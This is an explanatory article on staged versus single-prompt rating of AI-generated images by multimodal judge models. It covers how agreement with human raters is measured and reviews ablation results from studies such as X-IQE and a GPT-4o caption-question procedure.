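# Staged questions for AI image raters and their agreement with human judgement

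## How a model rates an image in stages, and how agreement with people is measured

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text. Since 2023, researchers have used such models to rate pictures, mostly ones that other AI systems generated, on whether they match the caption someone typed, look real, and look good. A model used this way is called a judge model. It receives the picture, instructions, and usually the caption, and it returns a score, a choice between two pictures, or a yes or no. An evaluator can ask for the overall verdict in one request, which is called single-prompt rating, or use staged questioning, which splits the task into a sequence of prompts that runs from simple to complex and keeps the earlier answers available to the model.

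The alternative is to ask people, which is slow and expensive. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), a test of judge models on AI-generated images, hired 15 people with professional experience in photography and image quality at about $10 an hour, for a total of about $15,000. To limit fatigue, each person rated at most 30 images a day, so the whole panel could rate at most 450. Crowd workers cost less. *TerraVis* (2026), which tests whether generated pictures are consistent with how the world works, paid them about $0.08 a rating for 13,500 ratings, three for each image. That is only about $1,080, but every new image generator needs a new round of ratings. *X-IQE* (Chen, Liu and Ding, 2023), an early attempt to use a multimodal model as the rater, also criticizes human ratings for reproducing poorly from one group of raters to another.

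Older automatic measures each compute one fixed quantity. The CLIP score, for instance, measures how close an image and a text lie in the internal representation of a model called CLIP. In their survey *Visual Generation in the New Era*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that this score cannot measure whether a picture of a molecule obeys the rules of chemistry. One can at least ask a judge model that question. They find that most recent image benchmarks use judge models, which typically have a rank correlation of 0.57 to 0.75 with human ratings (1 would mean the same ordering). They call that moderate and still want human ratings for calibration.

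### One picture, rated twice

A generator given the caption "a black cat standing on the hood of a white car" might return a picture of a grey cat beside a white car.

In a single-prompt rating, the evaluator sends the picture and caption with one instruction: "On a scale from 1 to 10, how well does this image match the caption? Reply with a number." If the reply is 8, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model missed the cat's colour, missed its position, or noticed both and treated them as minor.

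A staged version of the same rating could run as follows.

| Stage | Prompt | Answer that fits the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Describe this image in two sentences. | A grey cat stands on the ground next to a parked white car. |
| Objects | Is there a cat? Is there a car? | Yes to both. |
| Attributes | What colour is the cat? What colour is the car? | Grey; white. |
| Relations | Where is the cat in relation to the car? | Beside it, not on it. |
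| Overall score | The caption was "a black cat standing on the hood of a white car". Given your answers so far, how well does the image match it, from 1 to 10? | A lowish score, say 4, since the colour of the cat and its position are both wrong. |

The procedure does not guarantee a rating of 4. A model can report a grey cat at the third stage and still return an 8 at the last. The evaluator's choices could also affect the rating. For example, the full caption appears only at the end, but the second prompt already reveals the cat and the car. Such choices make steering possible, which is a change in the rating that comes from the wording, order or content of the questions and not from the image.

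Chen, Liu and Ding's procedure for MiniGPT-4, a small open model from 2023, had three main requests. The first asked for a description of at most 50 words, then a check for four signs of AI generation (faulty details, misplaced objects, strange colours, an artificial look), then a realism score out of 10. The second opened with the words "According to the image and your previous description", supplied the caption and asked for a match score out of 5. The third covered colour, composition, light and so on, and ended by asking for an aesthetic score out of 10. Each score was still in the conversation when the model gave the next one.

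Cui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *M3-AGIQA*, used a shorter, two-round conversation in which the model gave a description and then a rating in one of five words from "bad" to "excellent". They also fine-tuned the model on such conversations and trained a second network to predict human scores from its output. Their results therefore do not separate the effect of the stages from the effect of the training.

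### Three designs that often share a name

Staged questioning in one conversation is easy to confuse with two other methods, partly because researchers use "chain of thought" for more than one of them. Chen and colleagues call their three-request conversation a hierarchical chain of thought, but "chain of thought" more often means a single reply in which the model reasons before it answers.

A checklist is a set of separate, usually yes/no, questions whose answers the evaluator combines into a score. In its purest form, the model receives each question in a separate request and can't see its other answers. For the cat picture the questions might be: Is there a cat? Is there a car? Is the cat black? Is the car white? Is the cat standing on the hood? Three of the five answers are yes, so the score is 0.6. The questions can be asked in any order. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) score this way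 in *MDMR-Bench*, a benchmark for pictures that combine several reference images. Gemini-3-Pro writes the questions and answers each with Y or N, and the score on each of five aspects is the share of yes answers. Some checklists do put their questions in order. Wu and colleagues describe one benchmark in which a failed question automatically fails the questions that depend on it, so a picture without a cat gets no points for the cat being black.

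In free step-by-step reasoning, the evaluator writes something like "think it through, then give a score", and the model reasons and scores in one reply. Its own text determines what it covers and in what order. With the cat picture, the reasoning might cover the lighting and the fur but not where the cat is standing. *VIEScore* (Ku, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) comes close to this design, since its judge model writes a rationale and then its scores in one pass, but it uses a list of sub-scores fixed in advance. It also combines them differently from most checklists. The overall score is the square root of the product of two numbers, the lowest sub-score for matching the instructions and the lowest for visual quality, so one failed requirement is enough to give the picture a low score. Under this kind of rule, the grey cat beside the car would get 0 for its match with the caption, not 0.6.

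Evidence for one design does not automatically apply to another, because the designs differ in what is being tested, which is whether the model can see its earlier answers. A staged conversation deliberately keeps those answers in view. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) defends removing them by sending one criterion per request, as a guard against halo effects, in which one good impression raises the ratings that follow. If a checklist beats a single prompt, the improvement may come from asking smaller questions, which would not justify asking them in sequence.

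The clearest evidence that such details matter comes from work on text. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judge models check written answers against lists of criteria and compared the verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models. Putting all the criteria into one request lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also led the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to give more "true" verdicts, especially for criteria early or midway in the list, while the larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. Asking for the verdict before the critique gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings, contrary to the common assumption that reasoning should come first. The study used no images or human raters, so it doesn't show which design suits image rating, but it gives good reason not to pool results from different designs.

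### Measures of agreement

Agreement is how closely the judge model's ratings match those of human raters. Suppose a generator makes four pictures for the cat caption. People rate them 2, 4, 6 and 8 on average, and the judge model rates them 6, 8, 7 and 9. The grey cat is the second picture, which people rate 4 and the model rates 8.

Pearson correlation measures how close the paired scores lie to a straight line. For each picture, the calculation multiplies the two scores' differences from their own averages. It then adds up these products and divides by the square root of the two sums of squared differences multiplied together, which here gives 8 / √(20 × 5) = 0.8. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores, so only the order counts. The model has swapped the second and third pictures, and the result is again 0.8. Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair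 of pictures. The model orders five of the six pairs as people do and reverses one, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs ordered as people do, which is five out of six, or 83%. When there are no ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a tau of 0.5.

None of the four measures depends on how high the scores are overall. The model's average is 7.5 and the people's is 5, but subtracting 2.5 from each of the model's scores would not change any of the four results.

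Allowing ties lowers the pairwise accuracy expected by chance. In *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4V score pictures out of 100. The picture with the higher score won, and equal scores counted as a tie. With three possible outcomes, two raters who answer at random agree 33% of the time. GPT-4V's choices matched the human ones in 51% of cases, which is a modest success compared with 33% but barely above the 50% expected by chance without ties.

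For pass-or-fail verdicts the obvious figure is raw agreement, the share of images on which judge and people give the same answer. It can mislead badly. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. If people pass 90 of 100 images and the model passes all 100, they agree on 90, so Po is 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.90 × 1.00 for the passes plus 0.10 × 0 for the fails, which is also 0.90. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90), or 0. The model caught none of the ten bad images, so it did no better than if it had passed every image without checking.

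Real data can come close to this. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), Lyu, Yao and colleagues used judge models to decide whether pictures express particular cultural values. On one value, one of their methods agreed with people in 106 of 120 judgements (88.3%), but kappa was 0.20. Both had said no in 104 of those 106 cases, and the method found two of the 16 cases where people said yes. When answers are more balanced, the correction for chance agreement is smaller but still large. In the *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), judge and human agree on 70.8% of verdicts, but Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa, is 0.41. For images alone, the figures are 66.5% and 0.28.

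Kappa compares two raters, while Krippendorff's alpha works with any number, allows for missing ratings, and can weight large disagreements on a five-point scale more heavily than small ones. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level.

A model's agreement with people can look quite different depending on the measure used. Zheng and colleagues compared Gemini-3-Pro with the majority of five people on 5,924 yes/no decisions and reported raw agreement of 0.853, kappa of 0.642, Pearson of 0.643 and Spearman of 0.862. Pearson and Spearman are always equal on yes/no data, so the Spearman figure must come from coarser data, presumably scores summed over many questions. Errors partly cancel in such sums, which raises the correlation.

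### The human yardstick, and why consistency is something else

Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with human ratings across seven image tasks, while the human raters had a correlation of 0.45 with each other. By that comparison, GPT-4o did nearly as well as another person would have, even though 0.40 sounds poor on its own. Agreement between people is the yardstick because a judge model cannot closely match "the human view" of a picture when people hold several views.

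The same comparison can show that a model falls short. In *SketchVLM* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash Preview rated marks that models had drawn onto images. Its kappa with people was about 0.51, well below the 0.85 to 0.92 that people reached with each other, though it would seem decent on its own. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses the comparison as a rule for text judges, counting a model as human-like if its average kappa with people is within one standard deviation of the human–human average, which was 0.801 in that data.

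A model can agree with human raters more closely than they agree with each other. Two annotators in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) rated the same 150 pairs of photo critiques, gave identical ratings 31.8% of the time and reached a Spearman correlation of 0.43. Three judge models reached correlations of 0.53 to 0.58 with those same annotators. Two erratic raters can easily differ from each other more than either differs from a steadier third, so matching human agreement is a low standard when people agree this little. Even high agreement does not prove that each label is correct, as *KnowVis* (2026) rightly notes of its five annotators, who reached an alpha of 0.766.

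Consistency is how closely ratings match each other across repeated runs, prompts or judge models, whether or not they match people's. Evaluators can measure it with the same statistics they use for agreement with people, replacing the human ratings with those from a second model or run. In their work on text judges, Zhang, Li and colleagues repeated each verdict five times and averaged the agreement over the ten possible pairs of runs. High consistency doesn't mean the ratings are useful. Ku and colleagues found that one older model, BLIP-2, gave every image a zero, so its ratings were perfectly consistent but useless. Low consistency is still a warning. When GPT-4V judged 70 pairs of generated pictures in 2023, its choices from separate scores matched its choices from direct comparison only 41% of the time, less often than either matched the human choice. The sample is small, but an evaluator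 who tried only one of the two methods would have missed this disagreement.

Several judge models can also agree on an answer that people don't share. Lyu and colleagues showed 60 pairs of pictures to three people and three judge models and asked which picture expressed a given value more strongly, with "about the same" as a third option. The models agreed with each other in 74% of cases (kappa 0.55), and the people agreed with each other in 54% (kappa 0.30). Measured against the human majority, the best model, Gemini, had a kappa of 0.30, and the other two had 0.12 and 0.14. Much of the gap came from the third option, which the majority of people chose for 30 pairs and the majority of models chose for five. Combining the models' answers by majority vote did not solve the problem, as the kappa was still only 0.15.

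## Why stages might help or harm

The idea of leading a language model from simple questions to complex ones comes largely from two prompting methods that Google researchers published in 2022. Those methods were for text problems with one right answer, such as sums and word puzzles. A rating is right only if it matches what people think, and research on human judgement gives reasons to expect both gains and losses from using stages for ratings.

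### Two prompting methods from 2022

Chain-of-thought prompting came first, in January 2022, when Wei, Wang and colleagues published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave language models eight worked examples with reasoning before each answer, and the models then wrote out similar reasoning for new problems. This more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. It did not help small models, which wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. On one-step problems, accuracy barely rose or fell.

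Least-to-most prompting followed in May 2022 and ordered the steps from easy to hard. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) took the name from educational psychology, where it means teaching a student a skill through a progressive series of prompts. One of the paper's tasks was to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine, learning" gives "keg".

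1. The model sees examples of how to split a problem, and then splits the new one. Here it produces a list of two problems: the shorter "think, machine" and then the original, "think, machine, learning".
2. The model solves the easiest problem and answers "ke".
3. The program adds that question and its answer to the prompt and asks the next question. The model now only has to add the "g".
4. This repeats until the last question, which is always the original problem.

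Staged image rating has the same structure, with the overall score as the last question. The main difference is that the evaluator usually writes the stages in advance and uses them for every picture.

The best-known result comes from SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a sequence of actions. On test items that need longer sequences than the training items, the GPT-3 model code-davinci-002 got 99.7% right with least-to-most prompting and 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting. The gain on GSM8K was much smaller, from 60.87% to 62.39%. It came mostly from problems with five or more steps, where accuracy rose from 39.07% to 45.23%. Accuracy on two-step problems fell slightly, from 76.68% to 74.53%.

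These figures come from models that are more than four years old. Many current models reason at length without being prompted to, so stages probably add less for them. The pattern still matters because rating a simple picture may be closer to a two-step problem than to a long one.

Zhou and colleagues also explain that SCAN went so well because its commands are easy to split. They found that a way of splitting math problems did not carry over to common-sense questions. Nearly every GSM8K problem that the method failed became solvable once a person supplied a good split, but they point out that someone who can split a problem correctly has more or less solved it. The case for stages is therefore weaker for "Is it a good picture?", which has no agreed split, than for "Does the image match the caption?", which splits fairly naturally into objects, colours and positions.

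### When splitting an estimate helped people

Forecasting researchers studied the same question in people decades earlier. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. The researchers measured error as the ratio between the estimate and the true value, so 1 is perfect and 2 means off by a factor of two.

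| Quantity | Error, direct estimate | Error, split estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Area of the US | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| World wheat production | 45.71 | 6.92 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.89 | 46.77 |

Splitting helped with five of the six very large numbers and hurt with three of the four small ones. Where it hurt, the difference was statistically significant only for Argentine immigrants.

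MacGregor and Armstrong give three conditions for splitting to work. The whole should be hard to estimate, the parts should be easier to estimate than the whole, and the errors in the parts should not lean strongly in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44), but if one is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the product is only 4% too low. The immigration estimate did not meet the second condition, because people disagreed as much about each part as about the total, and their median guess for one part, the US population, was off by a factor of about two.

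It is debatable how far this applies to image rating. A rating on a scale from 1 to 10 cannot be wrong by a factor of 93, so the largest gains are not possible. The condition about easy parts applies better. "Is there a cat?" is clearly easier to answer than "How well does this image match the caption?", but "How good is the composition?" may be no easier than "How good is the picture?" On this reasoning, stages should help more with rating caption match than with rating beauty.

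### How an earlier question changes a later answer

Splitting a judgement also puts the questions in an order, and survey researchers have long known that question order can change the answers. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1948 experiment in which 37% of Americans said the US should admit Communist reporters. The figure was 73% among people who had first answered whether a country like Russia should admit American reporters. The earlier question apparently brought fairness to mind.

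Stark and colleagues repeated two older survey experiments with 25,640 people in 12 countries between 2013 and 2015 to check whether the results still held. In one, respondents said whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. In the US Gallup sample, 65.0% said yes when this question came first, and 54.8% when it came after a question about a serious birth defect. The drop was about 20 points in two German samples, and there was none in Japan. Answers to the birth defect question barely changed with the order. One explanation is contrast, in which a strong reason makes the next one look weaker, but the effect also appeared in some countries where that explanation predicted none.

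The closest human parallel to staged rating is asking people about a part and then about the whole, and the evidence that the first answer affects the second is weak. In a 1991 experiment, 100 people rated their satisfaction with their relationship and with their life in general. The two answers correlated at 0.67 when the relationship question came first and 0.32 when it came second, as if people who had just rated their relationship based their overall answer on it. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated this with 7,460 people and found correlations of 0.38 when the relationship question came first and 0.44 when it came second, a small difference in the opposite direction. Among the 470 people who did this task before any other, the correlation was 0.41 in both orders. It would therefore be wrong to cite the 1991 result as proof that asking about a part first makes it dominate the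 judgement of the whole.

Rating one item can also change how people rate the next. In *The cost of asking*, White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020) describe their earlier experiments with pairs of adverts or celebrity faces, one appealing and one not. When people rated the first item instead of just looking at it, they gave the second a more extreme rating, further from the first. The researchers again found clear evidence of the effect in four new experiments with a workplace survey, involving 868 people.

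If judge models showed the same contrast effect as people, a high score for realism would lower the next score, whereas a halo effect would raise it. Research on people therefore doesn't predict whether a given stage will raise or lower a model's rating, though it gives good reason to try more than one order. Asking a model to describe the picture also differs in practice from asking it to score one aspect, since a score is a judgement that later scores can move towards or away from.

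### The arithmetic of averaging

The best mathematical argument for asking several questions is that their errors may cancel. Suppose a judge model gives k sub-scores, each equal to the true quality plus a random error. Each error has variance s² (the average squared size of the error), and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the sum has two parts, k × s² from the errors themselves and k(k − 1) × r × s² from the way they move together. Taking the average means dividing by k², which gives:

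variance of the average = s²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With six sub-scores and s² = 1, the variance is 1/6, or 0.17, if the errors are unrelated (r = 0), and (1 + 5 × 0.6) / 6, or 0.67, if r = 0.6. The variance therefore falls by only 33% when the errors are correlated, compared with 83% when they are unrelated. Adding more questions helps little when r = 0.6, because the variance is still 0.62 with 24 sub-scores and never falls below 0.6.

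There is reason to expect judge models to make correlated errors. *An Evolutionary Agentic Approach for Open-ended Image Quality Perception* (2026) describes a "holistic bias", in which a model lets the overall quality of a picture determine its score on a separate aspect. The paper takes the images that people rated 3 or lower out of 5 on that aspect and measures what share of them the model rated 4 or higher. A model with this bias may score the lighting, the colour match and the cat's position all too high in a beautifully lit picture of a grey cat.

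A staged conversation could make this worse, because keeping the earlier scores in view may well raise r. The formula also assumes that someone averages the scores. In many staged designs, the model instead states an overall score at the end, so its errors may not have cancelled.

### The arithmetic of a chain

The argument against stages is that mistakes accumulate. Suppose a rating has four stages, the model gets each one right 90% of the time if the previous ones were right, and it never recovers from a mistake. The chance that all four are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 66%. Raising that chance to 80% would require about 95% accuracy at each stage.

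Something like this happened in the last-letter task, where accuracy with least-to-most prompting fell from 94.0% for lists of four words to 74.0% for lists of twelve. A success rate of about 97.5% per word would produce the second figure. Zhou and colleagues found that most errors came from dropping or adding a letter while joining, and few from picking the wrong last letter. But accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting fell much further, from 84.2% to 31.8%. A long series of stages can lose accuracy at every stage and still beat the alternative, so the 66% is a reason to avoid stages only if a single prompt does better.

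The assumption that the model never recovers from a mistake is also too pessimistic for pictures, because the final score depends on the image and the questions as well as the earlier answers. If the description wrongly mentions a black cat, the model still has the picture when it gives the overall score, and it may notice that the cat is grey. Suppose it gives the right final score half the time after an earlier mistake, and 90% of the time otherwise. The first three stages are all correct 73% of the time, so the final score is right in 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.5, or 79%, of cases. Whether a staged rating beats a single prompt can therefore depend on how often the model checks its earlier answers against the picture, which an evaluator can only find out by testing.

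Stages can help because the earlier answers record details that a quick verdict might skip, even though those details were already in the picture or the model. Once the model has written "beside it, not on it", the mismatch with the caption is hard to miss. The questions also add information, since a question about shadows indicates that shadows matter. But the questions can do harm if the model tends to say yes whatever the picture shows (yes-bias) or answers from the caption's words instead of the image (caption leakage).

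### Why the parts may not add up to the whole

Even perfect sub-scores leave the problem of how to combine them. A fixed average assumes that each aspect always counts for the same amount, and people may not judge that way. Take two aspects, how well a picture matches its caption and how good it looks, and suppose people give these overall scores:

| Match | Looks | People's overall score |
|---|---|---|
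| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 10 | 2 |

A weighted average reproduces the second row only if the match has a weight of 0.2, and the third only if looks have a weight of 0.2. With those weights, the picture that is perfect on both gets 4 instead of 10. No choice of weights fits all three rows, because these people give a picture little credit for one aspect when it fails on the other. Taking the lower of the two scores would come closer, but it errs in the opposite direction by treating a picture with one flaw like a picture with several.

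The combining rule seems to matter in practice, at least for text. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compares holistic instructions, which ask for one overall judgement, with analytic ones, which ask about each criterion. For one essay task with complicated instructions, four of five analytic versions produced slightly better agreement with people than the holistic one did. The best had a Kendall's tau of 0.464, against 0.437. On a different task, called IF, analytic prompts produced much worse agreement than holistic ones, with a tau of 0.167 against 0.536 for GPT-4o and 0.166 against 0.470 for a Llama model. One likely reason is that the researchers combined the criteria using Pareto dominance, a strict rule under which one answer beats another only if it is no worse on any criterion and better on at least one, so a single wrong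 sub-score can change the result.

The problem doesn't arise when the overall score is defined as a sum. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of grading student answers, the total is the sum of the criteria scores, so the researchers calculate it instead of asking a model for it. On 91 of 103 criteria, replacing one human grader with a model did not lower agreement within the group. But that success depends on a marking scheme that fixes what each part is worth, and people have no such scheme when they judge whether a picture is beautiful.

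Staged questioning can ask the model for an overall score instead of combining its answers with a fixed formula. The score then depends on the model's own weighting, which may differ from people's. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* had several judge models choose between a human's and a model's critique of the same photo. For all but the strongest critique-writing models, the winner depended on which judge was choosing. The paper attributes this to differences in the judges' preferences, not in what they perceived. If the same is true of ratings, questions that help a model see the picture more accurately may not bring its overall score closer to people's.

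### What changes along with the order

Even if a staged prompt produces ratings closer to people's than a single prompt does, the move from simple to complex questions may not be the cause, because the two prompts usually differ in many other ways. The differences for the cat picture are listed below, along with the comparisons that would separate their effects.

| What changes | In the cat example | A comparison that isolates it |
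|---|---|---|
| Order | Objects come before colours, and colours before the overall score | Ask the same questions in a shuffled order |
| Added criteria | Only the staged version mentions colour and position | Name the same criteria in the single prompt |
| Scoring scale | One version might explain what a 4 means and the other not | Use the same scale and explanation in both |
| Output format | The model writes sentences before its number | Ask for the same answers and the number in one reply |
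| More text | The staged version has longer prompts and replies | Add equally long but uninformative questions to the single prompt |
| Earlier answers in view | The model can read "grey" when it gives the score | Delete the earlier answers before the last question |
| Timing of the caption | The full caption appears only at the end | Show it at the same point in both versions |

Researchers who work on text already treat several of these as separate factors. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) distinguishes splitting a judgement into aspects from replacing a sliding scale with checks that a judge can verify, and warns that splitting is not always better. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) treats the scoring format, choice of traits, score scale and prompt wording as distinct influences on agreement.

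Wei and colleagues gave a good early example of how to separate such changes. They suspected that chain-of-thought prompting might work for reasons other than the reasoning itself, so they tested three substitutes on GSM8K. To test whether extra computation was enough, they had the model write a row of dots as long as the equation it would have needed, then answer. Neither this nor writing the reasoning after the answer changed accuracy much compared with no reasoning. The second result suggests that the model has to write the reasoning first to benefit from it. Writing only an equation helped little on GSM8K, but it did help on problems with one or two steps.

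Those results may not hold for judging, since the text judges that Zhang, Li and colleagues tested often did best when they gave the verdict before the critique. But an evaluator could easily adapt the dots test to images by replacing the early stages with equally long questions unrelated to quality, such as what time of day the picture shows. If agreement with people rose just as much, the content of the stages could not be the reason. Testing the order is even easier, since the evaluator only has to shuffle the same questions and leave the overall score for last.

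## Experiments in which added stages raised agreement

In experiments from May 2023, November 2024 and March 2026, three groups of researchers compared a staged rating with versions that lacked some of the stages. All three found that the full version agreed better with people. None of the groups shuffled the questions or replaced a stage with filler of the same length, so the experiments show that several changes together helped, but rarely which one was responsible. The oldest and weakest model gained the most. When GPT-4o rated a full set of pictures, the staged method and a good one-pass prompt did equally well.

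### Three scores in one conversation

In X-IQE, the three-request conversation that Chen and colleagues designed, MiniGPT-4 rates realism, then caption match, then aesthetics, with an analysis before each score. The researchers expected the realism rating to help with caption match, because generated pictures tend to match their captions less well than real photos do. They put aesthetics last because flaws that the model finds while checking realism also matter for beauty, and knowing the caption helps it judge composition and visual impact. Their reason for putting realism before caption match seems weak here, because every picture in the test of agreement came from an image generator.

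A worked example in the paper suggests how earlier answers can carry over into later stages. The picture has the caption "A yellow and blue train stationary at a train station". In the realism stage, MiniGPT-4 reported blurry windows and a slightly off-centre train, and gave 5 out of 10. In the match stage it gave 4 out of 5, listing as discrepancies a train that tilted to the left and an uneven platform, neither of which relates to the caption. The model seems to have kept looking for flaws after the question changed, which probably lowered the match score by a point. Its aesthetics reply broke off before the overall score, and it gave that score, 7 out of 10, only after a further prompt.

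Chen and colleagues ran an ablation, in which they removed parts of the method to measure what each contributed. They used AI-generated pictures made for captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photos. The figures for caption match and aesthetics are Pearson correlations with human ratings. The realism figure is the share of generated pictures that the model recognized as generated.

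| What the model received | Realism | Caption match | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain request for a score | 0.021 | 0.118 | 0.030 |
| Criteria added | 0.0 | 0.082 | −0.162 |
| Criteria and a fixed output format | 0.698 | 0.263 | 0.259 |
| The same, after the realism stage | – | 0.381 | 0.369 |
| The same, after the match stage | – | – | 0.351 |
| The same, after both stages | – | – | 0.418 |

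The jump to 0.698 in the realism column is hard to interpret without the share of real photos that the model wrongly flagged, because a judge that called every picture fake would score 1.0. Real and generated pictures got similar realism scores on average, although real photos got more 7s and generated pictures got more 5s.

Criteria on their own made the ratings worse. Chen and colleagues explain that MiniGPT-4 tended to give its score before analysing anything. In early trials it also switched between percentages and scales of different lengths, and mixing scales lowers any correlation. The fixed format, a list of named fields ending with the score, solved both problems. The improvement could therefore come from analysing first, or just from getting comparable scores.

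The version with criteria and a format is the right baseline for the stages because it already produces decent ratings from a single prompt. The earlier stages raised agreement over that baseline by 0.118 for caption match and 0.159 for aesthetics. The full method raised agreement over the plain request by 0.263 and 0.388, but more than half of each gain comes from the criteria and format, which don't require a conversation.

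It is less clear why the earlier stages helped. Adding the realism stage also adds the description, so the gain in caption match may come from describing the picture rather than rating its realism. For aesthetics, the realism stage alone raised agreement by 0.110 and the match stage alone by 0.092, while both together raised it by 0.159. The two stages are quite different, yet their gains were similar and partly overlapped, as one would expect if any extra look at the picture helps, whatever the question.

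A halo effect could also produce these results. If people who like a picture also rate its caption match higher, a model that keeps its scores for each picture close together will agree with them more, even if it extracts no more information from the picture. The researchers could have tested this by deleting the earlier scores and keeping the description.

Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the pictures people rated, or how many people rated them, which makes it hard to judge whether the differences are due to chance. If people rated 1,000 pictures (the researchers drew 1,000 captions from COCO), the rise in caption match from 0.263 to 0.381 is about three standard errors, treating the two versions as independent samples. If they rated 100, the rise is less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

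Agreement also stayed low in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.418 means the model's scores account for about 17% of the variation in people's scores (0.418² = 0.175). This correlation is higher than those of the paper's two automatic baselines, the CLIP score (0.137 for caption match) and an aesthetics predictor (0.067), but the single prompt with criteria and a format also beats both.

The experiment used one small model, with 13 billion parameters and an image encoder trained on low-resolution images, typically 224 pixels square. It is a little surprising that the method worked, because chain-of-thought prompting did not help small models in 2022. Chen and colleagues credit much of the success to the strict output format. Current models capture more detail and follow a format reliably, so at least the gain from the format is probably much smaller now.

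### How repeatable the X-IQE scores were

Chen and colleagues also measured consistency by repeating the realism rating three times at each of several temperatures (the temperature sets the amount of randomness in a model's choice of words). Krippendorff's alpha fell as the temperature rose, and the 13-billion-parameter model was more consistent than a 7-billion-parameter one at every temperature. The paper compares these results with alphas of 0.11 for general annotators and 0.53 for experts. The comparison favours the model, because the human figures measure agreement between different people, while the model's figures measure agreement between repeated ratings by the same model.

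This test does not show whether stages make ratings more consistent. The researchers repeated the realism rating, which comes first in the conversation, so the model had no earlier scores in view. To find out, they would have needed to repeat the caption match or aesthetics rating with and without the earlier stages.

Both models also failed more than 10% of the time to give a usable realism score, even after follow-up requests for a number. In these cases, they often replied that it was unclear whether the picture was AI-generated. They rarely had this problem with caption match or aesthetics.

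In a final experiment, X-IQE ranked four image generators on DrawBench, a set of 200 difficult captions. It placed Stable Diffusion 2.1 last, while ImageReward and HPS, two scoring models trained on human preferences, placed Stable Diffusion 1.4 last. Chen and colleagues conclude that their method handles vague captions and lettering in pictures better, and they give two captions as examples. The DrawBench pictures had no human ratings, so the result shows only that the automatic raters disagree.

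### Questions written from the caption

Tu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Evaluation for Text-to-image Generation*, built a longer procedure around GPT-4o. It works as follows for one of the paper's captions, "a black cat standing on the hood of a white car".

1. **Extraction.** GPT-4o reads the caption without the picture. It lists the objects (cat, car), their attributes (black, white, one of each) and their relations (standing on). From this list it writes questions about appearance, attributes and relations, such as "Is the color of the cat black?"
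2. **Description and answers.** GPT-4o receives the picture and the questions, but not the caption. It describes each object and then answers the questions in full sentences.
3. **Explanation and scoring.** GPT-4o compares the answers with the list from the first step, and explains and scores each one from 0 to 10. It then summarizes the results for appearance, attributes and relations, and gives an overall score.

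The researchers keep the caption out of the second step to prevent caption leakage. This works only partly, because the question about the cat's colour still contains the word "black".

The scoring prompt lists the answers and the extracted information as inputs, but not the picture, so GPT-4o cannot correct a wrong description at that step.

The test set has 301 pictures from three versions of Stable Diffusion, with about eight questions per picture. Three people rated every picture by going through the same three steps, which may favour the staged method. For the ablation, Tu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 150 of the pictures, chosen at random, with different parts of the procedure removed.

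| Version | Spearman | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 0.505 | 0.382 |
| No answers before scoring | 0.484 | 0.356 |
| No description before the answers | 0.459 | 0.349 |
| Answering and scoring merged into one step | 0.404 | 0.314 |
| No decomposition | 0.368 | 0.285 |
| No extracted list | 0.332 | 0.250 |

Removing the extracted list of objects and attributes lowered the correlation most, by 0.173. GPT-4o still wrote questions from the caption and answered them, but the correlation was lower than with no decomposition at all, a version that appears only in the appendix and that the paper does not describe. Adding questions without the list therefore seems to have reduced agreement, although the gap between these two versions is small enough to be chance. A real reduction would fit the finding of Zhou and colleagues that success on math problems depended heavily on splitting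 the problem well.

Merging the answering and scoring steps lowered agreement by 0.101. Tu and colleagues attribute the drop to caption leakage, since GPT-4o could see the caption while it answered questions about the picture. That is plausible, but the drop may also have occurred because the merged request required more work in a single reply. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

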